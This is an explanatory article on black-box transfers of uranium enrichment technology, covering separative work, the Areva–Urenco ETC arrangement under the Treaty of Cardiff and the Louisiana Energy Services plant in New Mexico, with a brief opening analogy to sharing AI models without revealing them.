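# Black-Box Transfer of Enrichment Technology: Sharing Output Without Know-How, and What It Implies for Shared AI Compute

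## What is a black-box transfer of enrichment technology?

In a black-box transfer, a supplier provides a working uranium enrichment plant, or its output, to a party that is not allowed to learn the design of the plant's critical parts. Those parts are gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of one isotope in uranium until it can fuel a power reactor. Russia has supplied centrifuge plants to China on such terms since the 1990s, and centrifuges designed by the British, Dutch and German group Urenco run on similar terms in France and the United States. Companies and governments that want to share AI computing capacity have a comparable problem, because they want partners to use a powerful model without receiving a copy of it or learning how its developer made it.

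### Enrichment, and why the machines are secret

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, whose atoms split in a reactor and release heat. Most reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry guide. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235 to that level.

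The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to sort them by mass, and their masses differ by only 1.27 per cent. A centrifuge separates them by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Molecules with the heavier isotope concentrate towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in the lighter one. Two streams leave the machine, one a little richer in uranium-235 than the gas that went in and one a little poorer.

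A single machine changes the concentration too little and handles too little gas to be useful alone, so engineers link many machines into a cascade. Each stage sends its richer stream forward to the next stage and its poorer stream back to an earlier one for another pass. Engineers add stages to reach a higher concentration and add machines within a stage to produce a larger quantity.

A good centrifuge design is worth a lot of money. On the association's figures, a centrifuge plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity for work that took 2,500 in the older gaseous-diffusion plants. The technology also takes a long time to develop. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) compared national centrifuge programmes and found that they needed about 15 to 20 years, and that outside help saved only a few. In 2022, four companies (Russia's Rosatom, Urenco, China's CNNC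 and France's Orano) had over 99 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity.

The other reason for secrecy is that the centrifuges used to make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to 90 per cent or more, which is weapons material. A hidden centrifuge plant gives off so few signs that outsiders have great difficulty finding it. McGoldrick (2011) also warns, in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, a study that Areva helped to fund, that a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can, without strictly breaking the treaty, build an enrichment plant, produce weapon-usable material and then withdraw on three months' notice.

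A single leak has already spread enrichment technology to several countries. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts that in 1974 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, then working in the Netherlands, obtained classified design documents from the Urenco programme. Khan went on to lead a Pakistani laboratory, and his network passed enrichment technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. So the drawings a company protects as trade secrets are largely the same ones its government wants to keep from other states.

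### What an enrichment plant sells

Enrichment plants sell their output in separative work units, or SWU. The unit measures how much sorting a plant has done. It depends on how much material passes through and on three concentrations of uranium-235: in the natural uranium that enters (the feed), in the enriched uranium that leaves (the product) and in the depleted waste (the tails). The calculation gives every kilogram of uranium a value that depends only on its concentration *x*, written as a fraction:

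V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for a half-and-half mixture, which is the least sorted, and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the value of the feed.

Take one kilogram of fuel-grade uranium at 4.5 per cent, made from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, with 0.25 per cent left in the tails. No uranium-235 disappears on the way, so the plant needs (4.5 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25) = 9.22 kilograms of feed, and 8.22 kilograms end up as tails. The values per kilogram come to 2.78 for the product, 5.96 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed:

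2.78 + (8.22 × 5.96) − (9.22 × 4.87) ≈ 6.9 SWU

Refuelling a reactor with 20 tonnes of such uranium therefore takes about 184 tonnes of natural uranium and about 137,000 SWU. The World Nuclear Association gives a similar figure of about 140,000 SWU a year for a typical large reactor. A plant with a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year, which Georges Besse II in France reached in 2016, can supply about 55 such reloads a year. European centrifuges deliver 40 to 100 SWU a year each, so a plant of that size would need roughly 75,000 to 190,000 of them.

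The same formula shows why governments worry about plants that only make fuel. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 208 SWU if the tails stay at 0.25 per cent. About 145 of those SWU, or 70 per cent, go into reaching 4.5 per cent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel.

Little of this involves the machine, which matters for the black box. A diffusion plant and a centrifuge plant that do the same job supply the same number of SWU. The 20 tonnes of enriched uranium travel as uranium hexafluoride in about 13 standard cylinders. Their owner can weigh them, test a sample, turn the contents into fuel or sell them to another utility, but can't learn from them how to build a centrifuge rotor.

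Customers do not necessarily know how the plant ran, either. A utility usually delivers natural uranium and buys enrichment as a service, under a contract that sets the tails concentration used for billing. The enrichment company may then run the plant at a lower tails concentration, use less of the customer's uranium than the contract assumes, and sell the surplus. The customer still gets the product it ordered, but utilities have begun to ask for a share of the gain.

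### What the box covers

In a black-box transfer, as Glaser defines it, the technology holder (the party that controls the know-how) supplies the sensitive equipment ready-made. The operators, or even the owners, cannot access information that is commercially secret or useful for proliferation.

The black box is nearly literal, since an outer casing encloses the rotor, bearings and other sensitive parts of each centrifuge. The technology holder's staff do the final assembly at the plant, and the machines need no maintenance afterwards, so an operator has no ordinary reason to open one. Someone who did see inside would learn some of the design, but Glaser thinks the decisive knowledge lies in manufacturing techniques and tolerances, which nobody can learn by examining a finished part.

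An operator can still learn a good deal from outside the casing. Glaser lists the rotor speed, the gas feed rate, the degree of separation per machine, its capacity in SWU and the amount of uranium it holds, all of which technology holders treat as proprietary. The operator also sees most of the principles behind the cascade layout and, over the years, becomes good at running a modern plant. A black box therefore protects knowledge of how to build a centrifuge much better than knowledge of how to run a centrifuge plant.

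Exporting governments have adopted the idea in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). Under these guidelines, suppliers selling enrichment plants based on established technology should withhold the technology needed to design and manufacture the equipment, as far as is practicable, and should seek the recipient's agreement to "conditions that do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". They should share the information needed for regulation and for safe installation and operation, but only as much as necessary and without revealing the enabling technology. Partners in a joint enrichment enterprise may still share designs among themselves if they agree to. The guidelines are not binding in international law. The governments in the group apply them through their own legislation, as they explain in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent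 Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

### Who does what

When a state builds its own enrichment plant, its institutions can fill nearly every role. A black-box transfer separates these roles. The technology holder decides who may see the designs. The owner provides the capital and has a claim on the profits. The operator runs the plant day to day, and the host country is the state where the plant is located. A regulator, normally a host-country agency, licenses the plant and checks that it is safe and secure. The customer buys SWU or enriched uranium and may have no other connection to the plant.

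These roles combine in three main ways.

| Form | Technology holder | Owner and operator of the plant | Host country | What the other side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied plant that the buyer operates (Georges Besse II) | Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), owned half by Urenco and half by Areva, now Orano | The buyer, Areva, through a subsidiary with small outside shareholders | France | A working plant and its output |
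| Plant that the technology holder's own group operates abroad (Louisiana Energy Services, New Mexico) | ETC | A Urenco subsidiary | United States | Capacity on its own soil, which it regulates but does not manage |
| Share in output from a plant at the technology holder's home (Angarsk) | Rosatom | Rosatom companies | Russia | A claim on enriched uranium through shares in a separate company |

In each case, one party owns the plant and another holds the know-how, but the know-how is exposed to very different degrees. At a supplied plant, the buyer's staff work among the machines every day, so the casing has to keep the design hidden from them. If the technology holder's group operates the plant, most of the people near the centrifuges are its own employees, but the building is subject to foreign law and foreign inspectors have reason to enter it.

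When a foreign party receives only a share of a plant's output, the sensitive equipment stays in the supplier's country. Ruchkin, in *International Uranium Enrichment Center in Angarsk*, describes the purpose of the Russian plan as supplying consumer countries reliably without transferring sensitive technology to them. An earlier French example is Eurodif, a diffusion plant with owners from France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. France ran the plant, and the other owners were entitled to part of the product but had no access to the technology. The term "black box" fits this arrangement only loosely, because the foreign party never receives any equipment, but as in a black-box transfer, it can use the plant's capacity without learning how to build another plant.

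### What each side wants

The buyer mainly saves time. Areva signed its agreement with Urenco in July 2006, and Georges Besse II began commercial operation less than five years later, in April 2011. By comparison, Glaser found that a centrifuge programme takes 15 to 20 years. The buyer also gets machines that already work at industrial scale.

A black-box customer gives up the chance to improve its centrifuges and depends on the technology holder for every later generation of machine. Canada objected to this when the United States proposed a black-box condition to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2008. According to McGoldrick, the Canadian government wanted to keep the option of buying centrifuge technology and upgrading it over time to compete on the world market.

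Some states will think this a bad deal, and cost alone is unlikely to change their minds. Glaser calculated that a country paying four times the market price for domestic enrichment would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of its nuclear electricity, because fuel is a small part of that cost. For a government that doubts its suppliers, that is a small amount to pay for protection against losing its supply.

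The technology holder earns money from the design without creating a rival that can copy it. I would not conclude from this that holders are eager to sell.

 

Glaser doubted that technology holders would supply partners without strong business ties to them, because doing so would put so much of their intellectual property at risk. He expected them to meet new demand by expanding their own plants. The deals involving Urenco technology fit that expectation. Areva became half-owner of the centrifuge maker as part of its deal, and in New Mexico Urenco supplied its own subsidiary.

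Governments want to limit the number of states that can build centrifuges, and many accepted the black box as a compromise. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuse to sell enrichment equipment to any state without a full-scale working plant. Most members rejected a ban and preferred to set conditions for buyers. When the United States accepted that approach in 2008, it asked for the black box as one of the conditions. Canada's objection delayed agreement until it and the United States agreed to limit the requirement to existing technologies. The guidelines now apply it to technologies that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Turkey also objected, arguing that a state in full compliance with its non-proliferation obligations should not be denied the technology, but by 2011 it seemed ready to drop its objection.

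The plants supplied by then are weak evidence that the compromise serves its purpose, because they all went to countries that could already enrich uranium themselves. Those countries, China, France and the United States, also had nuclear weapons before the centrifuges arrived, and Glaser remarks that proliferation concerns mattered little in these cases.

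## How could Areva own half of the centrifuge maker and not learn its designs?

France could already enrich uranium, but its process was becoming too expensive to run. Areva, its state-controlled nuclear group, therefore bought half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which designs and makes centrifuges for Areva's competitor Urenco. The shares gave Areva board seats and a claim on ETC's profits, and the wider deal gave it machines for a new French plant, Georges Besse II, but neither gave it the centrifuge designs. A treaty between four governments made access to those designs depend on a person's security clearance and work, not on share ownership.

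### Why Areva wanted Urenco's machines

Areva's old plant, Georges Besse I, at Tricastin in the Rhône valley, enriched uranium to fuel grade by pushing uranium hexafluoride through porous membranes about 1,400 times. CPDP's *Projet Georges Besse II*, the file for the French public debate on a replacement, put the plant's capacity at 10.8 million SWU a year and its share of world demand at about a quarter. At full capacity, the plant used the electricity of three of the four power reactors on the same site. A centrifuge plant of 7.5 million SWU a year, at 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, would draw about 43 megawatts on average, roughly a twentieth of the output of one of those reactors.

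France had tried to develop a successor itself. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.3099* (2004), the decision clearing Areva's purchase, reports that the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), Areva's parent, dropped centrifuge development in 1978. The CEA then spent heavily on separating the isotopes with lasers, and gave that up in 2003. Areva and Urenco estimated that a new French centrifuge would take 10 to 15 years to become feasible on an industrial scale. The European Commission thought such a machine was extremely unlikely to be as effective as Urenco's, which had been in continuous development for more than thirty years.

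Areva also held talks with JNFL, the Japanese enrichment company, but chose Urenco as "by far the most economic, the least risky and the quickest solution". Areva's enrichment sales were €727 million in 2003, about 9 per cent of its revenue, and rising electricity prices were making that business less competitive every year.

### From Almelo to Cardiff

Urenco could not sell the technology on its own. Its centrifuges came from a joint programme that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970. The French government told parliament in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord entre les Gouvernements* (2005) that the treaty forbids any transfer of centrifuge technology developed in the programme unless the partners conclude a specific cooperation agreement with the outside state. Areva therefore needed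 a treaty between France and the three governments as well as its contracts with Urenco.

Before the sale, Urenco separated making centrifuges from enriching uranium. It moved its centrifuge factories, intellectual property and staff into ETC, with money to run them, and kept the enrichment plants in another subsidiary. Areva could then buy half of ETC without acquiring any part of Urenco's enrichment business, and the two groups could keep competing for the same utility customers. Urenco recovered some of its past investment, and ETC gained a second large customer.

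Nuclear Engineering International reported that an early memorandum foresaw cooperation on the design and construction of centrifuges as well as on research. The final terms were stricter. According to an article in the trade newsletter *NuclearFuel* of 19 December 2005, the companies left open in 2002 how much Areva would see, then agreed in 2003 that neither would have direct access to centrifuge design information. ETC would hold the designs and do the research. The article is reprinted in *François Fillon visite l'usine Georges-Besse2 au Tricastin* (2009), a press release from Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire", a French anti-nuclear network with its own reasons for circulating it.

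Areva and Urenco signed the share purchase on 24 November 2003. The European Commission cleared it on 6 October 2004, and ministers of the four governments signed the Treaty of Cardiff on 12 July 2005. The company contracts would lapse unless the treaty was in force by the end of 2005, but it did not enter into force until 1 July 2006, according to the official text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland...* (2007). The companies must have agreed to wait, because their chief executives completed the deal two days after the treaty took effect, as Areva (2006) announced. Enerzine's *Areva et Urenco créent l'entreprise commune ETC* (2006), a report on a French energy news site, adds that all centrifuge work by either partner would from then on go through ETC.

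### What the treaty lets a shareholder know

The treaty defines "Urenco" and "Areva" to exclude ETC, although each owns half of it. It therefore treats both owners as outsiders to ETC when it comes to centrifuge secrets.

Article VII(2), the central rule, requires each government to ensure that ETC's present and future shareholders do not gain access to classified information "by reason of such shareholding", whether they hold the shares directly or through another company. The rule applies equally to Urenco and Areva, but it was less of a burden for Urenco because the people who had developed the machines had worked there until Urenco moved them to ETC.

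The treaty's definition of classified information covers documents, drawings, and information embodied in equipment and components, so a finished centrifuge itself contains classified information. An Areva technician who opened a centrifuge without authorisation would break the same rules as a technician who photographed a drawing.

The phrase "by reason of such shareholding" leaves a gap, presumably on purpose. Areva cannot demand the designs as an owner, but the phrase does not stop an Areva employee from receiving classified information for another reason, such as a task at the plant. In those cases, Annex II requires anyone given access to information graded confidential or above to need it for their work and to hold clearance at the matching level from a national security agency. They must also be a national of one of the four states, unless the Quadripartite Committee, the supervisory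 body on which each government has one vote, unanimously agrees otherwise.

French citizens pass the nationality test, and France's own agency gives them clearance, so the remaining barrier for an engineer at Tricastin is need to know. Someone who runs a cascade has to know how it behaves when the gas pressure changes, but has no obvious need to know how ETC winds a rotor. The treaty doesn't list what an operator needs to know, so how well the designs are protected depends on how strictly people apply that test.

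A side letter to the treaty requires the French government to apply the security and classification rules that the three Urenco governments already follow under Almelo, rather than set its own, until the committee agrees on a replacement. The letter is attached to Smith's *Cardiff Agreement* (2007), an email that circulated inside the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission after an Areva manager sent the regulator a copy.

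Annex II requires classified papers to travel between countries by diplomatic bag or another agreed secure route. A visitor to a restricted area needs written accreditation, sent in advance, that states how long it lasts and the highest classification it covers. The hosts must also be told which subjects the visitor may see classified material on. Staff register documents graded secret or higher and count them once a year. The receiving state may not lower a document's grading without the consent of the state it came from.

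If information leaks, or is reasonably suspected to have leaked, the national agency must promptly tell the committee and the other three agencies, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent another leak. Only the state where the leak happened can prosecute. If there is a leak at Tricastin, the three Urenco governments may give evidence to the French authorities, but they cannot bring the case themselves.

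Article II(2) to (4) limits Areva's freedom to use its experience with the machines to develop a rival, which secrecy alone would not have prevented. Suppose Areva's engineers wanted to develop a better centrifuge bearing for sale. Areva would first have to offer the project to ETC. If ETC declined, Areva could do the work but would have to offer ETC the results on fair and reasonable terms before using them. Areva could use the bearing only if ETC did not accept within four months. The governments accepted the same restriction on research that they pay for or promote. It covers only work intended for commercial use.

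New knowledge goes to ETC in other ways too. Under Annex I, the industrial rights from ETC's research belong exclusively to ETC, and the governments may not contest them. Under Article II(10), the governments must help to pass on to ETC any centrifuge technology that arises in a plant using its machines, such as the one at Tricastin. If ETC uses that technology in a new design, that work is classified, and Areva has no right as a shareholder to see it.

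Areva received assurances of supply in return. Under Article II(6), nothing in the treaty shall hinder either owner's right to buy as many centrifuges from ETC as it certifies it needs, so the promise to deliver them comes from the companies' contracts. Urenco could otherwise have kept the newest machines for itself, but Article II(7) obliges the governments to ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries.

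The treaty runs for 30 years and then renews automatically for ten years at a time. A government that wants to leave at the first opportunity, in 2036, must give notice by the middle of 2035. Even after a government leaves, Article XIV keeps the provisions on classified information in force until the governments agree on replacements. This matters more for a black box than for most commercial arrangements, because the machines will still be in France when the treaty ends.

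### Two competitors with one supplier

The deal also raised competition concerns in the EU, because Areva and Urenco together sold more than 80 per cent of the enriched uranium bought in the European Community and now intended to buy all their centrifuges from a company they jointly controlled. The deal was too small to require a review by the European Commission, so France, Sweden and Germany asked the Commission to examine it.

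ETC's draft shareholders' agreement required unanimous board approval for the budget and business plan, for new sales contracts outside the budget, and for any agreement between ETC and one of its owners. Each owner appointed half of the board. The European Commission found that, under the contracts as drafted, Areva and Urenco could each block the other from buying more centrifuges than already planned.

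Blocking an enricher from getting more centrifuges also keeps it from raising output much, because it has little spare capacity. Centrifuges run continuously for their whole working lives, since switching them off and on again risks damaging them. They are also expensive to buy and cheap to run, so an owner has every reason to use them fully. Urenco was using between 90 and 100 per cent of its capacity.

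Most utilities told the officials that they would order only about 2 per cent less enrichment if the price rose by 5 per cent. Holding back 2 per cent of supply could therefore raise the price by about 5 per cent, if no other supplier made up the difference. The alternatives were limited, because the American company USEC ran costly diffusion plants and EU policy restricted imports from Russia. Two firms that could veto each other's expansion would have had the means and the motive to keep capacity scarce.

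The other worry was that ETC's directors would learn how many centrifuges each owner was ordering and when, which would reveal that owner's future capacity. The draft contracts required directors to keep this information confidential. The Commission did not think this was enough, because the directors could also hold posts at the parent companies, which paid them. It found it "inconceivable" that they could forget what they had learned when they returned to their commercial work.

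Areva and Urenco met these objections with commitments that became part of the clearance:

- ETC's executives, and no longer its board, decide on additional centrifuge orders from the owners. The executives have to act in ETC's own commercial interest, the terms may not be more favourable than those of other contracts with the owners, and the responsible government committee must approve. If the order would force ETC to invest more than a confidential sum, set below €20 million, the decision goes back to the board.
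- The executives have no contracts with either owner. Directors may not hold commercial responsibilities for enrichment at Areva or Urenco, may not pass on sensitive business information, and must return or destroy it when they leave.
- Both companies give the terms of their enrichment contracts, including prices, to the Euratom Supply Agency, the EU body that oversees nuclear fuel supply. If prices look out of line, the agency can allow more imports from Russia.

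ETC's auditors check the first two every year. These firewalls protect order books and prices but would not keep a rotor design secret. A director may still have "purely technical responsibilities in enrichment plant management", so an Areva plant manager could sit on ETC's board. Owners may also exchange sensitive business information with ETC when project management or technical support requires it. The treaty's clearance rules are meant to keep the centrifuge design secret from such a director.

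Four respondents objected that Areva would stop looking for its own technology, a concern more closely related to the black-box arrangement. The European Commission accepted that Areva would lose its incentive to develop an alternative, but judged the harm "marginal and speculative" because a new enrichment technology takes 10 to 20 years to develop and might fail. The judgment was reasonable as a forecast for the enrichment market, but it left France without a serious prospect of its own centrifuge.

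### Who works inside Georges Besse II

At Georges Besse II, Areva, the plant's owner, paid for the centrifuge assembly building but gave control of it to ETC, which held the technology. Areva handed over the keys in 2008, Enerzine reported, and ETC's French subsidiary then took charge of assembling the centrifuges with parts from ETC's workshops in Germany and the Netherlands. The assembly building was the only place on the site where the insides of the machines would be visible.

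Areva's staff take over once the machines are closed and connected. They learned to run cascades under working conditions, partly at Urenco's plant at Capenhurst in England, with technical support from ETC. Areva's subsidiary, the Société d'enrichissement du Tricastin, runs the French plant and, since Areva's restructuring, has belonged to the group now called Orano.

The new plant started later than planned. In 2004 its planners expected it to start in 2007. The first cascades were later due in the first half of 2009, and commercial operation began in April 2011. Some of the delay came from the approvals, since Areva did not own its half of ETC until July 2006. The arrangement saved Areva development time, but Areva had to wait for four governments to agree on who could see the machines.

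The European Commission put the cost of the plant at €3 billion, the same figure Enerzine reported when Areva became a shareholder. For a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year, this comes to about €400 per annual SWU.

In October 2023 Orano's board approved an extension of the plant by 2.5 million SWU a year, at a cost of about €1.7 billion. This would bring the total to 10 million, close to the 10.8 million of the old diffusion plant. As of 2026 the extension is still under construction, with first production planned for 2028. The new capacity costs about €680 per annual SWU, roughly 70 per cent more than the original plant. Inflation over two decades explains part of the difference, and the two budgets may not cover the same things, so the comparison does not prove that ETC has raised its prices. Orano had few ways to find out, though, because it could not realistically seek a competing offer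 from anyone else.

### The price of depending on ETC

When the European Commission looked for alternative suppliers in 2004, it found only potential ones. Russia had sold centrifuges to China, JNFL and USEC were working on new machines, and an Australian company was developing a laser process. Several firms the Commission consulted expected a broader market for enrichment equipment to develop, and the Commission thought ETC would at first sell mainly to its parent companies and later find other customers.

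That market has hardly developed. ETC still depends on Urenco and Orano for its orders, and both companies rely on it for their machines. Urenco created the technology, but it is in some ways as exposed as Orano because it can no longer decide alone how much ETC invests or how ETC develops the next generation of machines.

The weakness became clear after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Japan shut its reactors, Germany closed several, and demand for enrichment fell while new centrifuges were still going into service. In December 2011 Areva suspended its plan for a second centrifuge plant, in Idaho. Georges Besse II was filling up with centrifuges, and Urenco slowed its own expansion. With both customers supplied, ETC had little left to build and cut its workforce.

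Such a gap is hard for a centrifuge maker to withstand, because much of its know-how is manufacturing technique, and some of that is lost when experienced workers leave. An operator that knew the design might have tried to preserve part of that skill or move production elsewhere. Areva owned half of the company but could do neither.

Orders returned after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Western utilities began looking for enrichment outside Russia. In 2023 Urenco approved new cascades in New Mexico and the Netherlands, and Orano approved its extension at Tricastin. ETC then had to build up production for two competitors at the same time.

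The merger commitments remove an owner's veto over the other's order only while ETC's additional investment stays under the confidential limit. In 2004 the officials expected this to be enough, because ETC would have spare manufacturing capacity once it had finished the first round of plants. They did not foresee that ETC might shrink before the next large order. If such an order now required ETC to re-equip a factory at a cost above the limit, its board would have to agree unanimously, so the competitor's directors could block it. Orano could cite the treaty's rule against discrimination, but that would not get the machines built, and without the design Orano could not ask anyone else to make them.

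No public record shows either owner using its position this way. Both need new centrifuges, which gives each a reason to let ETC grow. The danger would be greater if only one of them wanted to expand.

### Was it a black box or a technology transfer?

The people involved described the deal in incompatible terms. Paul Dawson, who worked on strategy at ETC, told a nuclear conference at Versailles in December 2005 that the interesting parts of a centrifuge are under its cover and that Areva would not see them. "Areva won't learn how to build (TC-21) centrifuges", he said. The TC-21 was Urenco's newest model, and industry sources said it had more than twice the capacity of its predecessor. *NuclearFuel* used "black box" in its headline.

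Two months earlier, the French government had told parliament that Areva had negotiated "l'acquisition de cette technologie" (the acquisition of this technology). Reports for the Sénat and the Assemblée nationale also describe the alliance as a way for Areva to acquire enrichment technology. The European Commission wrote of a "transfer of the centrifuge technology to Areva", and the side letter to the treaty mentions a proposed "Technology Transfer Agreement" next to a "Cascade Supply Agreement".

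Each side was addressing a different audience. *NuclearFuel* reported that market sources in the Urenco countries had questioned whether Urenco's managers were right to share know-how with Areva, which had no centrifuge of its own. Urenco explained the secrecy terms to these critics in autumn 2005, and Dawson's remarks fit that effort. French ministers were asking deputies to approve a treaty and had little reason to discuss what Areva would not receive. Sortir du nucléaire, which wanted to embarrass the nuclear industry, claimed that France was renting the technology at great expense. The claim is wrong about the commercial terms, since Areva bought the cascades and half the company that makes them.

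The treaty defines "Centrifuge Technology" to include equipment and components as well as information and know-how, which resolves most of the contradiction. Delivering a closed centrifuge to Tricastin is therefore a transfer of centrifuge technology, even if the buyer never learns what is inside. The contract's name is also weak evidence that Areva learned the designs. According to the European Commission, the agreement with Areva concerned the building and operation of Georges Besse II, and ETC's agreements with Urenco's own enrichment business could also include technology transfer. These contracts most likely cover what a plant operator needs to use the machines. Enerzine described the share purchase more precisely than the ministers did, reporting that Areva was gaining access to the "utilisation" of the technology.

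The evidence for the black box is uneven. Article VII(2) directly supports the claim that Areva cannot obtain designs as a shareholder, and the assembly arrangements support the claim that only ETC has access to the open machines. The stronger claim, that nobody from Areva ever sees a component or a classified drawing, rests mainly on what Urenco's officials told a newsletter before the plant was built. The treaty would allow exceptions for cleared staff who need the information, and the agencies that grant these exceptions do not publish how often they grant them.

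Areva's operators can also observe the operating data on Glaser's list, such as rotor speed, and over the years they see how often the machines fail and how their output changes with age. Some of the basics were never secret, such as the typical range of rotor sizes and speeds that the European Commission printed in its public decision. France had a centrifuge programme until 1978, so Areva's parent could learn more from what the operators see than a newcomer could.

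In Eurodif, the company behind the old diffusion plant, Areva's subsidiary Cogema had been the only shareholder with access to the technology. At Georges Besse II, Areva's position was somewhere between Cogema's and that of Eurodif's foreign shareholders. It gained a modern plant, the skill to run it and a vote in the company that builds the machines. Areva would still have needed a development programme to produce its own centrifuge, which might not have been as good as the one it already had.

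## How was the black box applied to Louisiana Energy Services in the United States?

In the United States, Urenco kept the operation within its own group, unlike at Tricastin, where Areva bought centrifuges and runs them without access to their design. Urenco's subsidiary Louisiana Energy Services (LES), which trades as Urenco USA, runs a plant at Eunice, New Mexico, with centrifuges from ETC. LES began as a joint venture with American companies, but they had all left before the plant enriched any uranium. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a black box can keep designs from long-term partners, but better evidence on what happens when secret machines run under another country's secrecy law. Urenco's engineers in Europe need permission to receive some of the data that their own group's centrifuges produce at Eunice.

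### From Louisiana to New Mexico

Urenco looked for partners among the American utilities that would buy the plant's output. Public Citizen's *Urenco Limited* (2004), a profile by a campaign group critical of the project, traces the venture to 1987, when Urenco hired the engineering company Fluor to study the cost of an American plant. In June 1989 Urenco formed LES with a Fluor subsidiary and three power companies. Urenco held about 47 per cent, Duke Power 29 per cent and Fluor 13 per cent. Northern States Power, through a subsidiary, and Louisiana Power & Light each held less than 10 per cent. The three power companies needed enriched uranium for their 11 nuclear stations but had little use for a rotor design.

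The partners planned to spend $750 million on a plant at Homer, in northern Louisiana. Local opponents formed Citizens Against Nuclear Trash and joined the licensing case. They and several civil rights organisations objected that the site was very close to two mostly African-American communities. In 1997 the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a tribunal of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rejected the application. The board questioned the need for the plant and agreed that its location raised issues of environmental racism. The partners abandoned the project the following year.

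By 2002 Urenco had formed a new LES with Westinghouse and affiliates of the utilities Exelon, Entergy and Duke Energy. Westinghouse belonged to British Nuclear Fuels, one of Urenco's shareholders. The group first chose a site in Tennessee, where residents organised against the project and the county commission adopted restrictions stricter than the federal rules. In September 2003 LES moved the project to Lea County, New Mexico, where the state offered tax incentives.

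LES applied for a licence on 12 December 2003, for a plant of 3 million SWU a year. The NRC gave itself 30 months to review the application, and its licensing history of the plant, *Louisiana Energy Services Gas Centrifuge Facility*, shows that it met this limit. The staff finished their main safety review in June 2005, the licensing board held its hearings, and the NRC issued the licence on 23 June 2006. Construction began that August.

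Urenco was already buying out its partners. It owned 70.5 per cent of LES by April 2004 and bought Westinghouse's shares before the NRC issued the licence. The NRC's staff reviewed that purchase in May 2006 and concluded that LES still met the American rules on foreign ownership, control and influence. Exelon, Duke and Entergy left after LES received the licence, and Urenco became the sole owner.

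The utilities had therefore been shareholders only while LES chose sites and wrote applications. Unlike Areva at Tricastin, they never had staff working beside running centrifuges for years, and never saw how the machines aged. If they learned nothing important about the design, that may be because they left before there was much to learn.

### Three agreements

Urenco could not bring the technology into the United States under a company contract alone, because its three home governments controlled the secrets under the Treaty of Almelo. The governments signed a first agreement with the US government in Washington on 11 April 1990. The text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Three Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain...* (1990), permitted Urenco to give the joint venture the classified and proprietary information needed to obtain American licences.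 It also permitted sharing information needed for "otherwise preparing to construct and operate" a plant, so it covered somewhat more than licensing. The agreement was to last one year, while the governments tried to negotiate a fuller one.

They signed the fuller agreement, known as the Washington Agreement, on 24 July 1992. Germany's parliament approved it through the *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), which printed the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt. The agreement allows the transfer of centrifuge technology to build and operate a plant, and it contains the first version of the procedure for data produced there. The negotiators wrote it with the Louisiana project in mind, but it now governs the plant in Eunice, New Mexico.

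The agreement took effect on 1 February 1995, according to *Agreement between the three Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands...*, its entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Its first term was 30 years, with an automatic 15-year extension unless one side gave notice. The database lists no termination, so the agreement was presumably extended in February 2025 and will run until early 2040.

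The NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services (LES)* gives 9 June 2040 as the expiry date of the plant's current licence, about four months after the extension ends. The rules on peaceful use and on protecting classified information continue for as long as the technology stays in the United States, but Article II, under which Urenco may receive protected data from the plant, does not continue. The governments will probably have to renew or replace the agreement for Urenco to keep receiving that data.

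The third agreement became necessary when Areva bought half of ETC and planned its own plant in Idaho, because France was not a party to the 1992 agreement. The United States, France and the three Urenco governments signed it in Paris on 24 February 2011, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America and the Four Governments...* (2012) reproduces it in full. The agreement applies to any later American plant that Urenco or Areva owns and equips with ETC's technology, and it expressly excludes Eunice.

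### What the regulator had to see

A 1990 law requires an American enrichment plant to have an NRC licence. The NRC must hold a hearing before it issues the licence and must inspect the plant before it operates. The NRC had to learn a good deal about the machines to judge whether they were safe, so the agreements gave it information that a shareholder had no right to see.

Under all three agreements, classified papers go to the NRC first, although the 2011 text lets the parties arrange otherwise. The NRC gives each document an American classification and protects it at least as well as the sending governments did. The rules on secure transport, downgrading and who may read the papers resemble those of the Treaty of Cardiff. Owning a share in LES did not count as authorisation to read them.

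The outer casing hides the rotor from the operator, but it also has to hold the fragments if the rotor breaks at speed. The NRC needed evidence on this for licensing, and in May 2004 LES sent it a study of whether rotor debris could pass through the casing. According to the NRC's reply, *Request for Withholding Information from Public Disclosure* (2004), ETC had given LES the study under a non-disclosure agreement, and LES said it contained details of ETC's cascade design. The NRC agreed to keep the study from the public but reserved the right to send copies to consultants who had signed agreements to protect it.

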